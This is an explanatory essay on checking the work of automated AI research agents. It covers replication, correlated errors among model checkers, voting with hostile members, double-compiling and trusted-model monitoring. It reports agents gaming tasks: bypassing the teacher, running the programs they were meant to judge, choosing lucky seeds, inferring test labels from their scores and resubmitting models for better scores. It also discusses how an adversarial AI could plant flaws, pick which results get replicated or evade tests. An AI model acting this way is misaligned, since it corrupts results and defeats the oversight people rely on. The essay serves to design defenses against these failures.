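With a teacher at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, it is 0.75.

Each agent had its own sandbox. The agents shared findings through a forum, exchanged code, and sent predictions to a remote server that returned a score. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

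In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers then applied the two best methods to math and coding tasks, where they could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on math and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 on math but made the model worse at code. That method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

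A test on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, found a gain of 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's summary says that this test used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested on that system. The researchers suspect that they didn't get good enough initial judgments from the production model, so the result doesn't rule the idea out. But nobody could have predicted the result from the 0.97 alone, or by rerunning the code on the chat data.

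The agents also gamed the task, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. On math, one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually correct. On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others kept the random seed that happened to score best or worked out test labels from changes in their scores. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

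Limiting the number of submissions, as the filter experiment's sandbox would, helped only when the limit was as tight as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Looser limits only made the agents use their submissions more carefully. Some shortcuts on math and code also worked on the harder test problems set aside to catch overfitting. The researchers advise testing such methods on entirely new datasets, since the same shortcuts can work on a held-out part of the same dataset.

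The August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used several parts of the blind procedure. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper about its method, and the system froze the paper before any results came in. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another rejected methods whose code didn't match the paper. The agents submitted trained models without seeing the test examples, and a separate user account held the data for the final test.

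The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For deception, they closed 82%. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These two results are much stronger evidence than a high score on the original tests. However, the researchers measured only known problems that already have benchmarks, and experiments can't settle some questions.

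The agents' best methods also beat the proposals of 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid the humans $150 an hour. The researchers who ran the study don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they warn that the best of roughly 150 scores is partly luck.

The system rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, but this filter was too loose. With about 200 test questions, it could miss a loss of around 10 points. All ten winning models passed even though their scores for following instructions fell, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A laboratory that wants to rule out a 3-point loss would need many more questions.

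A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent submitted the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that this "makes replication the rational move," but it was repeating the test to select a good result, whereas a real replication counts every attempt. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

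The August study had more success near production scale. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the measured gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimizing for the same type of audit that measured its success, so the result doesn't show how the method would do on an entirely new test.

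### How well agents replicate papers

Agents can now rerun released code very reliably. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, an agent gets a paper's code and data and has to reproduce the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected 15 CORE-Bench tasks that had errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. On the corrected version, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%. In a small experiment, people who worked with an agent reproduced results about twice as fast as people working alone.

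The agents couldn't judge their own success, however. In repeated runs they succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. An agent's stated confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding which replications a laboratory should check.

Replicating a paper without its code is harder. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests agents on this with 20 papers. The best agent at the time averaged 21%. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* now lists Kimi K2.5 at 63.5% but doesn't state whether that is for the full test. Many newer scores may not be comparable. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), for example, graded only how well the agents had written the code, because full grading means running it, which is expensive.

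RECLAIM gives a clearer picture because it checks the results themselves.

| What the original authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

These figures probably understate what a leading laboratory could do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and ran each of the four agents they tested only once per paper. Failed attempts used 29% of their allowed computing time on average, so lack of time wasn't the main problem. The most common mistake was to rebuild a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

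The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* reports that one researcher tried to reproduce 255 papers without their authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%). The paper is often at fault when a replication fails, so no replicator should expect to reproduce every paper.

A failed replication is only weak evidence against a claim if the replicator often fails to reproduce true results. Suppose 80% of a laboratory's claims are true, and the replicator confirms 30% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. A success raises the probability that a claim is true from 80% to 98%, but a failure lowers it only to 74%. If the replicator instead confirmed 90% of the true claims, a failure would lower the probability to 29%. Before relying on failed replications, a laboratory should test how often its agents can reproduce results it already knows are right.

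Large public efforts have had the same trouble with failures. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 2026 event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to test 2,226 papers from a major conference. They fully reproduced 266. For 23% of the papers, at least one claim looked false or was in dispute. But different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and later review overturned some of the refutations. In one confirmed fault, much like the blank answers, padding (filler added to make texts equally long) had distorted an evaluation.

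The cost depends heavily on how much of a paper the agents try to reproduce. In RECLAIM, testing one claim in its cheapest form cost $12.21 per run and $66 per confirmed reproduction. SAI, a company that reviews research, used agents to check all 168 papers selected for talks at the same 2026 conference. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reports that the median cost of fully reproducing a paper was about $8,900, and that 17 papers cost over $100,000 each.

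程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports that SAI's agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. Four papers had become impossible to reproduce because the models they used were no longer online. A laboratory can avoid this problem by keeping the checkpoints behind its important results.

Replicating the filter experiment means training and testing another pair of small models, so it should cost about as much as the first experiment and far less than a production run. A trial on a much larger model may cost more than all the earlier work, and makes sense only after the cheaper replications have succeeded.

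### Replication against an adversary

Replication catches honest errors better than it catches reward hacking, because a second team using the same flawed metric may reproduce the hack. An adversarial AI can do even more harm if it controls what the second team repeats.

If the adversary writes the method description, it can put a flaw there. A report might define the score as the share of prompts with a deceptive answer and count everything else as honest. A second team that follows this definition will get the same false score of 4%. The adversary could also leave out a detail that a sound result depends on, so that the result fails to replicate.

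Comparing the description with the code catches some of this. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used an agent to audit 87 papers with available code and found 609 discrepancies, many of them between what a paper described and what its code did. Human researchers examined 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% of those incorrect. But this comparison can't reveal a flaw that the description and the code share. At least one replication should therefore start from the research lead's own question and use prompts and a definition of deception that the first team did not help write.

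An adversary that chooses which results get replicated will choose the sound ones. People should make the choice instead, at random and after the work is finished, from a log that the agents can't edit. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 results, of which an adversary has falsified 100. The laboratory replicates a random 10% of all its results, and a replication exposes a false result 70% of the time. It should expect to catch about seven false results, and the chance of catching at least one is over 99.9%. If the adversary falsified only one result, the chance of catching it is 7%. Random sampling is therefore useful against sabotage spread across many results, but the laboratory also has to replicate every result behind a major decision.

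Even against diffuse sabotage, the seven would be hard to recognize. If the replicator also fails on 30% of sound results, the same 1,000 replications produce about 297 false alarms. Someone would have to investigate about 300 failures to find the seven cases of sabotage, each of which might still look like an honest mistake. The replications would cost about $12,000 at RECLAIM's price per run, or nearly $9 million at SAI's median.

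If an adversarial AI also does the replication, its agreement with the original result is very weak evidence that the result is correct. A second copy of the same model could confirm a false result or reject a true one, and it might guess what the first copy reported without seeing it. Using a different model helps only to the extent that the two don't fail together. The laboratory can test a replicator by giving it some deliberately falsified claims, but an adversarial AI might recognize these and handle them honestly.

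For a decision as important as the filter, a person can repeat the main measurement without an agent's script. The research lead could write 500 new prompts, run both models on them and read the 1,000 answers, which would take a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each. The lead would notice hundreds of blank answers, but would still have to trust the training records to know that the two models differ only in the filter.

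## How independent different models are

Suppose a laboratory has three different models check every result, and each misses 5% of the faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.05³ of the faults, which is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. But suppose 30% of each model's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a misleading sentence in their shared instructions. Then all three miss 0.3 × 5%, or 1.5%, of the faults for that reason. Their other misses, 3.5% of the faults for each model, coincide by chance on only another 0.004%. The total is about 120 times what the laboratory would calculate by assuming independence.

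This is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers introduced in the 1970s. If each of n checkers misses a share p of the faults, and a share β (beta) of those misses has a common cause, all n miss

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

Adding checkers shrinks only the second term. In the example, a second checker lowers the share of missed faults from 5% to 1.6%, a third lowers it to 1.5%, and a tenth would change almost nothing. From then on, the laboratory can catch more faults only by using better checkers or making them less alike.

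### Why separate work fails in the same places

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions on every input and uses the majority's output. The method works best if the versions fail independently. But Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that writing them separately doesn't guarantee this.

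Let θ(x) (theta) be the share of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability under independence. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and programmers who work separately will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for all of them.

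The same applies to checkers, with faults in place of inputs. Suppose 90% of faults are easy, and each checker misses 1% of those. The other 10% are hard, and each checker misses 41% of those. Each checker still misses 5% overall, but 0.69% of faults get past all three, which is 55 times as many as if their misses were independent. Adding more checkers keeps helping, though slowly, with a fourth lowering the share to 0.28%.

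Majority voting can make failure more likely on the hardest inputs. If 70% of versions would fail on some input, one version picked at random fails 70% of the time. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, a majority of three fails 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. In the filter example, if most models would count a blank answer as honest, polling more models makes the wrong verdict more likely.

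Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ₁ or θ₂, and the probability that both versions fail becomes

E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example with easy and hard faults, two checkers that use the same method miss the same 1.69% of the faults. If a different 10% of the faults are hard for the second checker's method, both miss only 0.09%, compared with 0.25% if they failed independently.

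For instance, a person who reads the answers in the filter experiment will notice the blanks, but can't tell whether the test prompts influenced the filter. An agent that searches the filter's development logs for those prompts could find the leak without reading the answers. These checks have different weak points, so together they are more useful than two readings of the same code. The theory gives less guidance for majority votes. For systems that need two of three versions to be right, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule that people could verify in practice for choosing the best mix.

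### Programs by students and by coding agents

In the best-known test of independence, Knight and Leveson's 1986 *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 that independence would predict. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

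The shared mistakes appeared at both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds. Others forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle they form is either 0° or 180°, and checked only one of the two. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

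Their data also show a benefit from using several versions, although the result is often cited as a reason not to. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that across all possible groups of three from the 27 programs, majority voting was on average ten times more reliable than a single program. The groups varied widely, and some did considerably worse than some single programs.

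Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined five coding products, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The specification asked for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

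Voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs, which is also the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed together in each of the three languages. Voting therefore seems to have removed most of the individual mistakes and left the shared one.

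Both experiments used a single programming problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), using five languages and three prompt styles. They compared the gains from majority voting with the gains expected if failures were independent. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a majority of three and 91% for a majority of five. These gains were 43% and 44%, respectively, of those expected under independence.

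No pair of models did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time, while the best mixed pair was right 97% of the time. A laboratory with one clearly better model may therefore lose accuracy by letting weaker models outvote it. It can avoid this by using the weaker models only to raise objections, which someone then investigates.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used overall quantities, such as the grid's size, to judge whether values on a grid were connected, and ignored how the values were arranged. So two checkers that disagree on many cases may still share an underlying fault.

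### Shared errors in language models

Research checkers often have to make judgments rather than write programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how independent these judgments are. It compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

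Some of the overlap in models' errors is easy to explain, such as when one model is built from another. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. If a laboratory had chosen these two as checkers because different companies made them, the second would have added almost no independent check.

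The 60% figure needs careful interpretation. The random baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally plausible, which is seldom true. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and be counted as making the same error. For a checker that only accepts or rejects a result, how often two models are both wrong matters more than whether they choose the same wrong answer.

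It is less clear whether better models are more alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In the data with 71 models, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared. The two studies measured different things, one on multiple-choice questions and the other on code, and neither tested the leading models of late 2026. A laboratory therefore can't assume that its next generation of checkers will be either more or less independent.

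It would help to predict which models will fail together before relying on them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried this with file compression. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is two texts joined together, their distance is

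(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Say two texts compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes. If they have no patterns in common, the joined text compresses to 2,200 bytes and the distance is 1. If it compresses to only 1,500, the distance is about 0.42. The researchers then corrected for character frequency by comparing these distances with those between randomly shuffled texts.

Models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The excess of shared errors over chance was about half as large in the most distant group of pairs as in the closest. Grouping pairs by a standard measure of similarity in meaning showed almost no such difference. The method needs only ordinary output, but the average rank correlation was just −0.22, so a laboratory couldn't learn much from it about any particular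 pair. Even the most distant pairs shared more errors than chance predicts. The researchers haven't tested whether choosing distant models makes a group of checkers more reliable.

### Choosing checkers that differ

Some differences between checkers reduce the overlap much more than others.

| What differs | Effect on overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Models from one company agree on wrong answers 2 to 7 points more often | Kim and colleagues |
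| Base architecture | Models that share one agree 8 points more often | Kim and colleagues |
| Model | Votes of three gain 44% of what independence would give, against 27% with one model | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Programming language | 44% against 37% | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Style of prompt | 44% against 41% | Nogueira and colleagues |

Asking one model three times in different words is therefore a poor substitute for asking three models. Models with the same architecture often share much of their training data, which could explain why they agree more. None of these studies varied the training data alone, so their comparisons can't separate the effect of data from that of architecture.

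An easier option is to vary what the checker sees. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made the students' programs from 1986 fail, and reran the programs with slightly different inputs. Depending on the fault, the program failed again 0% to 99% of the time. In the filter experiment, the laboratory could reword each prompt and see whether the verdict changes. This may expose a grader that reacts to a particular phrase, but it would not help with blank answers.

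Theory favors changing the method, though the studies of language models have done little to test this. Aircraft designers routinely fit instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles, so that one kind of disturbance is less likely to cause errors in all of them. Research could similarly combine a reader of the raw answers, a statistical test on new data and a mechanical check of the logs. Changing models can't correct a mistake in the question itself. For example, some of the agents' shared failures in 2026 came from an ambiguous passage about angles in the specification they had all received.

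Keeping teams apart can also make errors harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which was an important way to catch errors in the requirements. A laboratory can reduce this problem by letting checkers ask the research lead questions and sending every answer to all the checkers. Knight and Leveson did something similar when a question exposed a general flaw in their specification.

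Direct measurement is the surest way to learn how much a group of checkers overlaps. A laboratory could plant 500 known faults in old results and count the ones that all the checkers miss. It should expect seven or eight if 30% of misses share a cause, and none if the misses are independent.

Finding no planted faults that escape all three checkers would rule out an overlap that large but wouldn't prove independence. To show with 99% confidence that the three together miss no more than 0.0125% of faults, the laboratory would need about 37,000 planted faults without one escape. Butler and Finelli likewise argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no practical experiment can establish that software versions fail independently at the very high reliability needed when lives depend on them. A laboratory should therefore plan around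 an overlap it can measure, such as 1%, rather than a much smaller figure obtained by multiplying the checkers' miss rates.

### Votes when a member may be hostile

Honest mistakes, the only kind considered so far, fall on easy and hard cases alike, but an adversarial AI would choose the hard ones. In the earlier example, all three similar checkers miss the same 0.69% of ordinary faults, but an adversary that knows which faults are hard can raise its chance of passing all three to 0.41³, or 6.9%. Using different methods helps even more against an adversary than against error. Two checkers with the same method both miss a hard fault 16.8% of the time. If the two use different methods and their hard faults don't overlap, an adversary's best chance of getting a fault past both is 0.41 × 0.01, or 0.41%.

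One of the checkers may be adversarial. Suppose a panel of n members votes, f of them are bad, and all the bad ones back the same false answer. The n − f good members must outnumber the bad ones to win, so n must be at least 2f + 1. The panel needs three members to withstand one bad member and five to withstand two.

This assumes that the honest members are always right. If each of three honest members misses 5% of faults, a majority accepts a false result 0.7% of the time. If one of the three is adversarial and votes to accept, only one honest member has to be wrong, and the figure rises to 9.8%. If a single objection were enough to stop a result, the figure would fall to 0.25%, because both honest members would have to miss the fault. But the adversary could then block any sound result by objecting to it. For a decision as important as using the filter in a production run, a false objection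 usually does less harm than a false approval.

The 2f + 1 rule also assumes that someone trustworthy counts the votes. Without one, the members have to agree by messaging each other, and a bad member can tell different members different things. Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must coordinate an attack when some of them are traitors.

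Three members can't guarantee agreement if one of them may be dishonest. Suppose agent A has to announce a decision on the filter to B and C. B hears "adopt" from A, but C reports having heard "reject". B can't tell whether A told them different things or C is lying. If C is lying, B has to adopt, because honest members must follow an honest announcement. But if A is the liar, C has heard "reject" from A and "adopt" from B, so C rejects for the same reason and the two honest members disagree. The argument extends to any panel of 3f members with up to f dishonest, by treating it as three blocs of f, so agreement needs at least 3f + 1 members.

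Four members can reach agreement even if one of them lies. B, C and D tell each other what they heard from A, and each goes with the majority of the three reports. If A lies, B, C and D all have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. If D lies, B and C each still have two true reports and one false one. Digital signatures can reduce the number of members required, because they prevent anyone from misquoting A. A simpler option for a laboratory is to have a program that no agent can alter collect the votes and publish one result. Then 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f faulty ones.

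In both formulas, f is the number of members that go bad, which is easy to miscount when several members are copies of one model. Copies have the same weights, so if training made one adversarial, the others may behave the same way. A panel of seven should survive three bad members, but if four are copies of one model, a single bad model controls the majority. To survive one bad model, the laboratory needs at least three different models, none with half the votes or more. A model distilled from another, or trained from the same base, may have to count as the same one. Agents that can communicate may also act as a bloc, as the July agents at OpenAI did through their shared package store.

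### Diverse double-compiling

In one well-studied case, diversity defeats a deliberate attack. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, which a computer can run. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a compiler binary that adds a back door whenever it translates a login program. When it translates the compiler's own source code, it adds both this behavior and the back-door behavior to the new compiler. The source code looks clean, and recompiling it with the bad compiler reproduces the attack. This resembles having an adversarial model check a copy of itself.

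David A. Wheeler's answer, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, uses a second, unrelated compiler (T) alongside the suspect binary (A) and its source code (S).

1. Compile S with T. The result, B, won't match A bit for bit, because T translates differently. But if T is sound, B does what S specifies.
2. Compile S again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compile S with A, which should reproduce A exactly.
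4. Compare C with A.

If A contains nothing hidden, A and B are different translations of the same program, so they should produce identical output from the same source, and C will match A bit for bit. If A contains a hidden addition that isn't in S, and T doesn't add the same thing, C and A will differ. Wheeler proved this formally and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that someone had corrupted on purpose.

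The method works only if T translates S correctly and does not contain a matching attack, though T may have other flaws or even be malicious in other ways. The compiler must be deterministic, so that the same source always gives the same binary, and the computers that run the steps and make the comparison must be trustworthy. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source to find any back door visible there.

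Wheeler needs only that nobody has put the same attack in both T and A, not that the two fail independently in the statistical sense. A laboratory can make this more likely by choosing an old compiler from an unrelated supplier as T. The exact comparison then reveals an attack, because it detects even one altered bit.

Few research steps allow such a comparison. Two sound replications of the filter experiment might give 4% and 5%, and a difference that small could conceal an adversary's tampering. Trained models rarely match bit for bit either. But a laboratory can make the comparison for steps with one correct output. For example, it could have two unrelated models write programs that apply the filter's published rule, then compare the lists of dropped documents. As long as the rule doesn't depend on rounding, any difference needs an explanation. A match would show that the list follows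 the rule, but not that the rule removes deception.

### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* applies redundancy to a whole model. It assumes that developers won't understand alignment well enough to prove that a model is safe before they start using models as researchers. It therefore argues that they should build many largely independent ways to catch a misaligned model, like the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. These checks include examining the model's internal workings, testing its behavior under pressure, and monitoring it after release.

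If one of these tests gives a warning, the developers look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in fine-tuning, change the training and try again. They repeat this until the warnings stop, or change plans if the same failure keeps recurring. In an early example reported by Anthropic, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking on coding tasks, and changes to the training partly corrected it.

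The proposal depends heavily on how independent the tests are. Suppose a laboratory has six tests, each of which misses 30% of misaligned models, and it trains new models until one passes all six. Assume that aligned models always pass and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. The table gives the chance that the model that passes is misaligned.

| | Half of attempts are misaligned | Nine in ten are misaligned |
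|---|---|---|
| Tests miss independently | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 30% of misses share a cause | 8% | 45% |

The plan works even if most attempts at alignment fail, as long as the tests are independent, but if the tests overlap moderately, it works only if alignment usually succeeds anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that the danger depends on the quality and variety of the tests and on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

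Real attempts depend on earlier ones, which makes the problem worse. Each time developers adjust the training until a warning disappears, they may select for a model that evades the test rather than one that is aligned. Anthropic thinks that a full set of excellent tests might withstand thousands of rounds of adjustment, but that two or three tests could fail after a handful. Holding back one test until the end would help, since the earlier rounds can't have selected for models that evade it.

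The proposal has the right kind of variety in Littlewood and Miller's terms. A test that examines a model's internal activity and one that monitors its behavior in use should fail on different cases, with less overlap than six language models reading the same transcript. But the tests are not fully independent. Anthropic notes that readable written reasoning makes several of them more effective, so those tests would weaken together if that reasoning stopped reflecting how the model reaches its decisions.

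To look for such shared weaknesses, Anthropic has researchers who know all the tests try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, they have found a gap in the whole set that they couldn't have found by measuring each test separately. Failure is weaker evidence, because a model can be misaligned in many more ways than a team can try. Anthropic expects the approach to work for models at about the level of human experts. A model far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find ways past the tests that no human team would think of.

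## Checking work with a trusted model or a mechanical verifier

Replicating every result, or putting it before a panel of different models, would take too many resources for everyday work. Having one other model review each result takes fewer. Ideally the reviewer is a trusted model, meaning one that the laboratory judges unlikely to be working against it. A stronger, less trusted model can then do the research while people read only a small part of it.

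In the filter example, the strong agent writes the grading script and the report. The trusted model gets both, along with the raw answers and the logs, and rates the likelihood of a serious problem from 0 to 100. If the score is above a threshold, say 70, a person reads the report and the trusted model's reasons. Otherwise the report goes through. The laboratory sets the threshold by how much its staff have time to read, since a lower threshold catches more bad work but also sends them more good work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for monitoring live agents, where a flag can also trigger an automatic safeguard.

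A mechanical verifier is a program that accepts or rejects work by fixed rules. It can check far fewer things than a model that reads the work, but the laboratory can rely on it without judging anyone's intentions.

### Grounds for trusting a model

Often the best reason to trust a model is that it is too weak to keep up a long deception without obvious slips, so any such deception would probably have been noticed. Developers also cite the model's training, the behavior of earlier models and alignment tests.

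Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes arguments of all these kinds about the company's own frontier models. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and gives four reasons to doubt that they have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, two of which support only the conclusion "somewhat unlikely". The report also concedes that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Good behavior is weak evidence in any case, as it is in a sandbox.

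A model's weakness is a better reason to trust it, but weak models are also worse checkers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which nine models searched source code for 21 known bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models could recall many of the older bugs from training, which inflates the gap. But of the nine bugs that no model could recall, the same three models found none, one and five, respectively.

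A laboratory may be able to close part of the gap by telling the checker what to look for. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs from the code alone, and 20 when the researchers also gave it the rule that each bug broke. The second figure is optimistic, because nobody knows in advance which rule a new bug will break. Still, the laboratory can write down its most important rules, such as "a blank answer never counts as honest".

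### The arithmetic of flags

Suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs, of which 10 contain sabotage. The trusted model catches 80% of the sabotaged outputs and falsely flags 5% of the others. It therefore catches 8 sabotaged outputs, misses 2, and falsely flags about 50 others, so only about one flag in seven is correct.

This check is still useful because people read 58 outputs instead of 1,000, and the share of sabotage among the unread outputs falls from 1% to 0.2%. However, reviewers will find nothing wrong with six out of seven outputs they read, so they may start to expect every output to be fine.

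If p is the share of outputs that contain sabotage, r the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of sound outputs that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When sabotage is rare, reducing false flags raises the share of flags that are correct much more than catching more sabotage does. If one output in 100 contains sabotage, and a checker flags 80% of sabotaged outputs and 5% of clean ones, about 14% of its flags are correct. Catching all the sabotage would raise that share to 17%, while flagging only 0.5% of clean outputs would raise it to 62%. If only one output in 10,000 contained sabotage, about one in 600 of the original checker's flags would be correct.

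Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for a much rarer problem. After learning that its models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe.

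No team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so the search depended on the model. But finding four known incidents is weak evidence that the search missed nothing. If it caught only half of such incidents, it would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four.

### Measured catch rates and false alarms

Researchers usually test a checker by planting errors and counting how many it finds. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports such a test on AI papers, along with a human review of everything the checker flagged in 60 papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to various models and two commercial review tools. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) covers altered citations in legal documents. In the hard examples, the citation names the right case but the wrong page.

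| Work checked | Share of faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers (*To Err Is Human*) | 60% of 90 | 17% of the checker's findings |
| Psychology papers (Litvak) | 30% to 71% of 100, depending on the system | Not measured |
| Hard citations in court opinions (*Is this Citation on Point?*) | 36.5% to 60.6%, depending on the model | Higher when the share found was higher |
| Program code (Help Net Security) | 71% of 21 for the best model | Not given |

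The 80% in the worked example is therefore somewhat high, at least for faults that take some care to find. Newer models may do better on papers than GPT-5.5, the best system in Litvak's June 2026 test.

Only 17% of the checker's findings in *To Err Is Human* were false, compared with six flags in seven, but that checker was looking for mistakes of any kind, which are common. It found 263 real ones in 60 papers, and human reviewers considered 86 of them substantive. If a laboratory's reports were similar, 1,000 of them would contain more than 4,000 mistakes that the checker could find, about 1,400 of them substantive, with ten cases of sabotage somewhere among them. A reviewer might learn nothing about intent from a correct flag, so people should begin with the faults that would change a decision, whatever caused them.

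Pooling the systems in Litvak's test raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. Running the same model three times added nothing. For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

An agent's report that leaves out 90 timed-out prompts has the same kind of fault. Giving the trusted model the logs may help, but Litvak cites an earlier benchmark on which models were bad at spotting deletions even when they had both the original and the edited document. Requiring every report to state how many prompts timed out would be more reliable, because a missing number is obvious.

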